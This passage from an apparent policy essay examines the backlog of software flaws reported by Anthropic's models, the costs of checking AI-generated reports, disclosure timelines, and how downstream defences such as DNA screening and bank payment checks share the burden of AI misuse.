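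Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that maintainers have released fixes for 629 reported flaws, but only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. So 217 understates what the project has achieved.

Even by the higher figure, fixes are falling behind reports. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes. Since then, maintainers have received about 640 reports and released about 100 fixes a month. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws without a fix, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside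 review and some of those won't be real flaws.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, so it isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

### What slows the fixing

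People have to check the reports, and there aren't enough reviewers. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws by November, and Anthropic calls this review the rate-limiting step. In October, it introduced a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. This removes the bottleneck of outside review but gives maintainers more work.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By VulnCheck's count, he had assessed 25 of them, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, so he checked about four reports for every real flaw. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate doesn't apply to unreviewed reports. It also includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

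Checking findings carefully before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own scanning project has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with evidence that a maintainer can reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. But he has a stake in the comparison, and Anthropic has struggled to check tens of thousands of findings this way.

A software patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic notes that a large share of real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws that owners have patched on only some devices. Some equipment, such as power station controls, is hard to update. Fixing a flaw in a shared technical standard requires changing many products together.

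Waiting to patch is also becoming riskier. Anthropic has normally given maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027, because other people's models increasingly find the same flaws. VulnCheck saw signs of this rediscovery in the ledger's 1,654 duplicates, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second record of a flaw that Anthropic had already found. The evidence for rediscovery is therefore Anthropic's statement, which includes no figures.

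A shorter disclosure deadline helps if it makes maintainers act sooner, but if they can't, attackers learn the details of a flaw they can still exploit. Anthropic says it will agree on longer schedules for software that is hard to update.

Lawfare argues that governments should spend less effort on model guardrails and more on securing computer systems, because everyone will eventually be able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That may be right in the long run, but only about 100 fixes arrive each month, and restricting the strongest models is one of the few ways to give maintainers more time.

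### Harms with few chokepoints

Some harms are harder to stop at a later step than those that DNA order screening or software updates can prevent. Sellers can refuse suspicious orders for restricted chemicals, but any supermarket sells the ingredients for the toxic household gas in the earlier example.

The most useful place to intervene in fraud is the payment, where a bank can delay an unusual transfer and warn the customer. But the victim has authorised the payment and may insist on making it, and a transfer to a swindler can look just like a transfer to a new landlord. Banks also can't undo the months of deception that come before the payment in a romance scam.

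Persuasion has even fewer such points, because much of the harm is done once someone believes a falsehood. A social network can remove a thousand fake accounts that post the same message, but in a private conversation with a chatbot, the provider may be the only other party able to notice a problem. If the chatbot is an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, there may be no other party who could notice.

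The same model can therefore need different safeguards for different subjects. Weak refusals matter more when the model's output can cause harm directly than when a supplier will check the user's next step.

### Who pays for the later checks

Relying on these defences lets AI developers keep the income from their models while others pay to make those models safe. DNA suppliers have to buy screening software and check customers. Esvelt expects the new American policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers. NIST has to write the standards and test the suppliers, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts it will get the money to do so in time.

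In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. The requirement would fall on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support such a law, since it would stop competitors from saving money by not screening.

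There is a good case for sharing some of these costs, since no AI developer could provide all these defences alone. DNA screening also stops attackers who never used AI, and most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger existed before its models found them. Gronvall wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

AI developers influence how quickly others have to strengthen their defences. A hospital that planned to replace its old equipment over ten years may have to do it in two if a new model makes that equipment easy to attack. The model's release causes the extra expense, but the hospital pays it and the model's price does not include it.

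Anthropic partly compensates maintainers with free scans and six months of its Claude Ultra subscription, and it includes a suggested fix with its reports where possible. But maintainers' biggest shortage is time. If each of the 5,087 reports took two hours to check, checking them all would take more than five years of full-time work, much of it by volunteers. AI developers could pay maintainers for every report they check, which would also give the developers a reason to send fewer bad reports.
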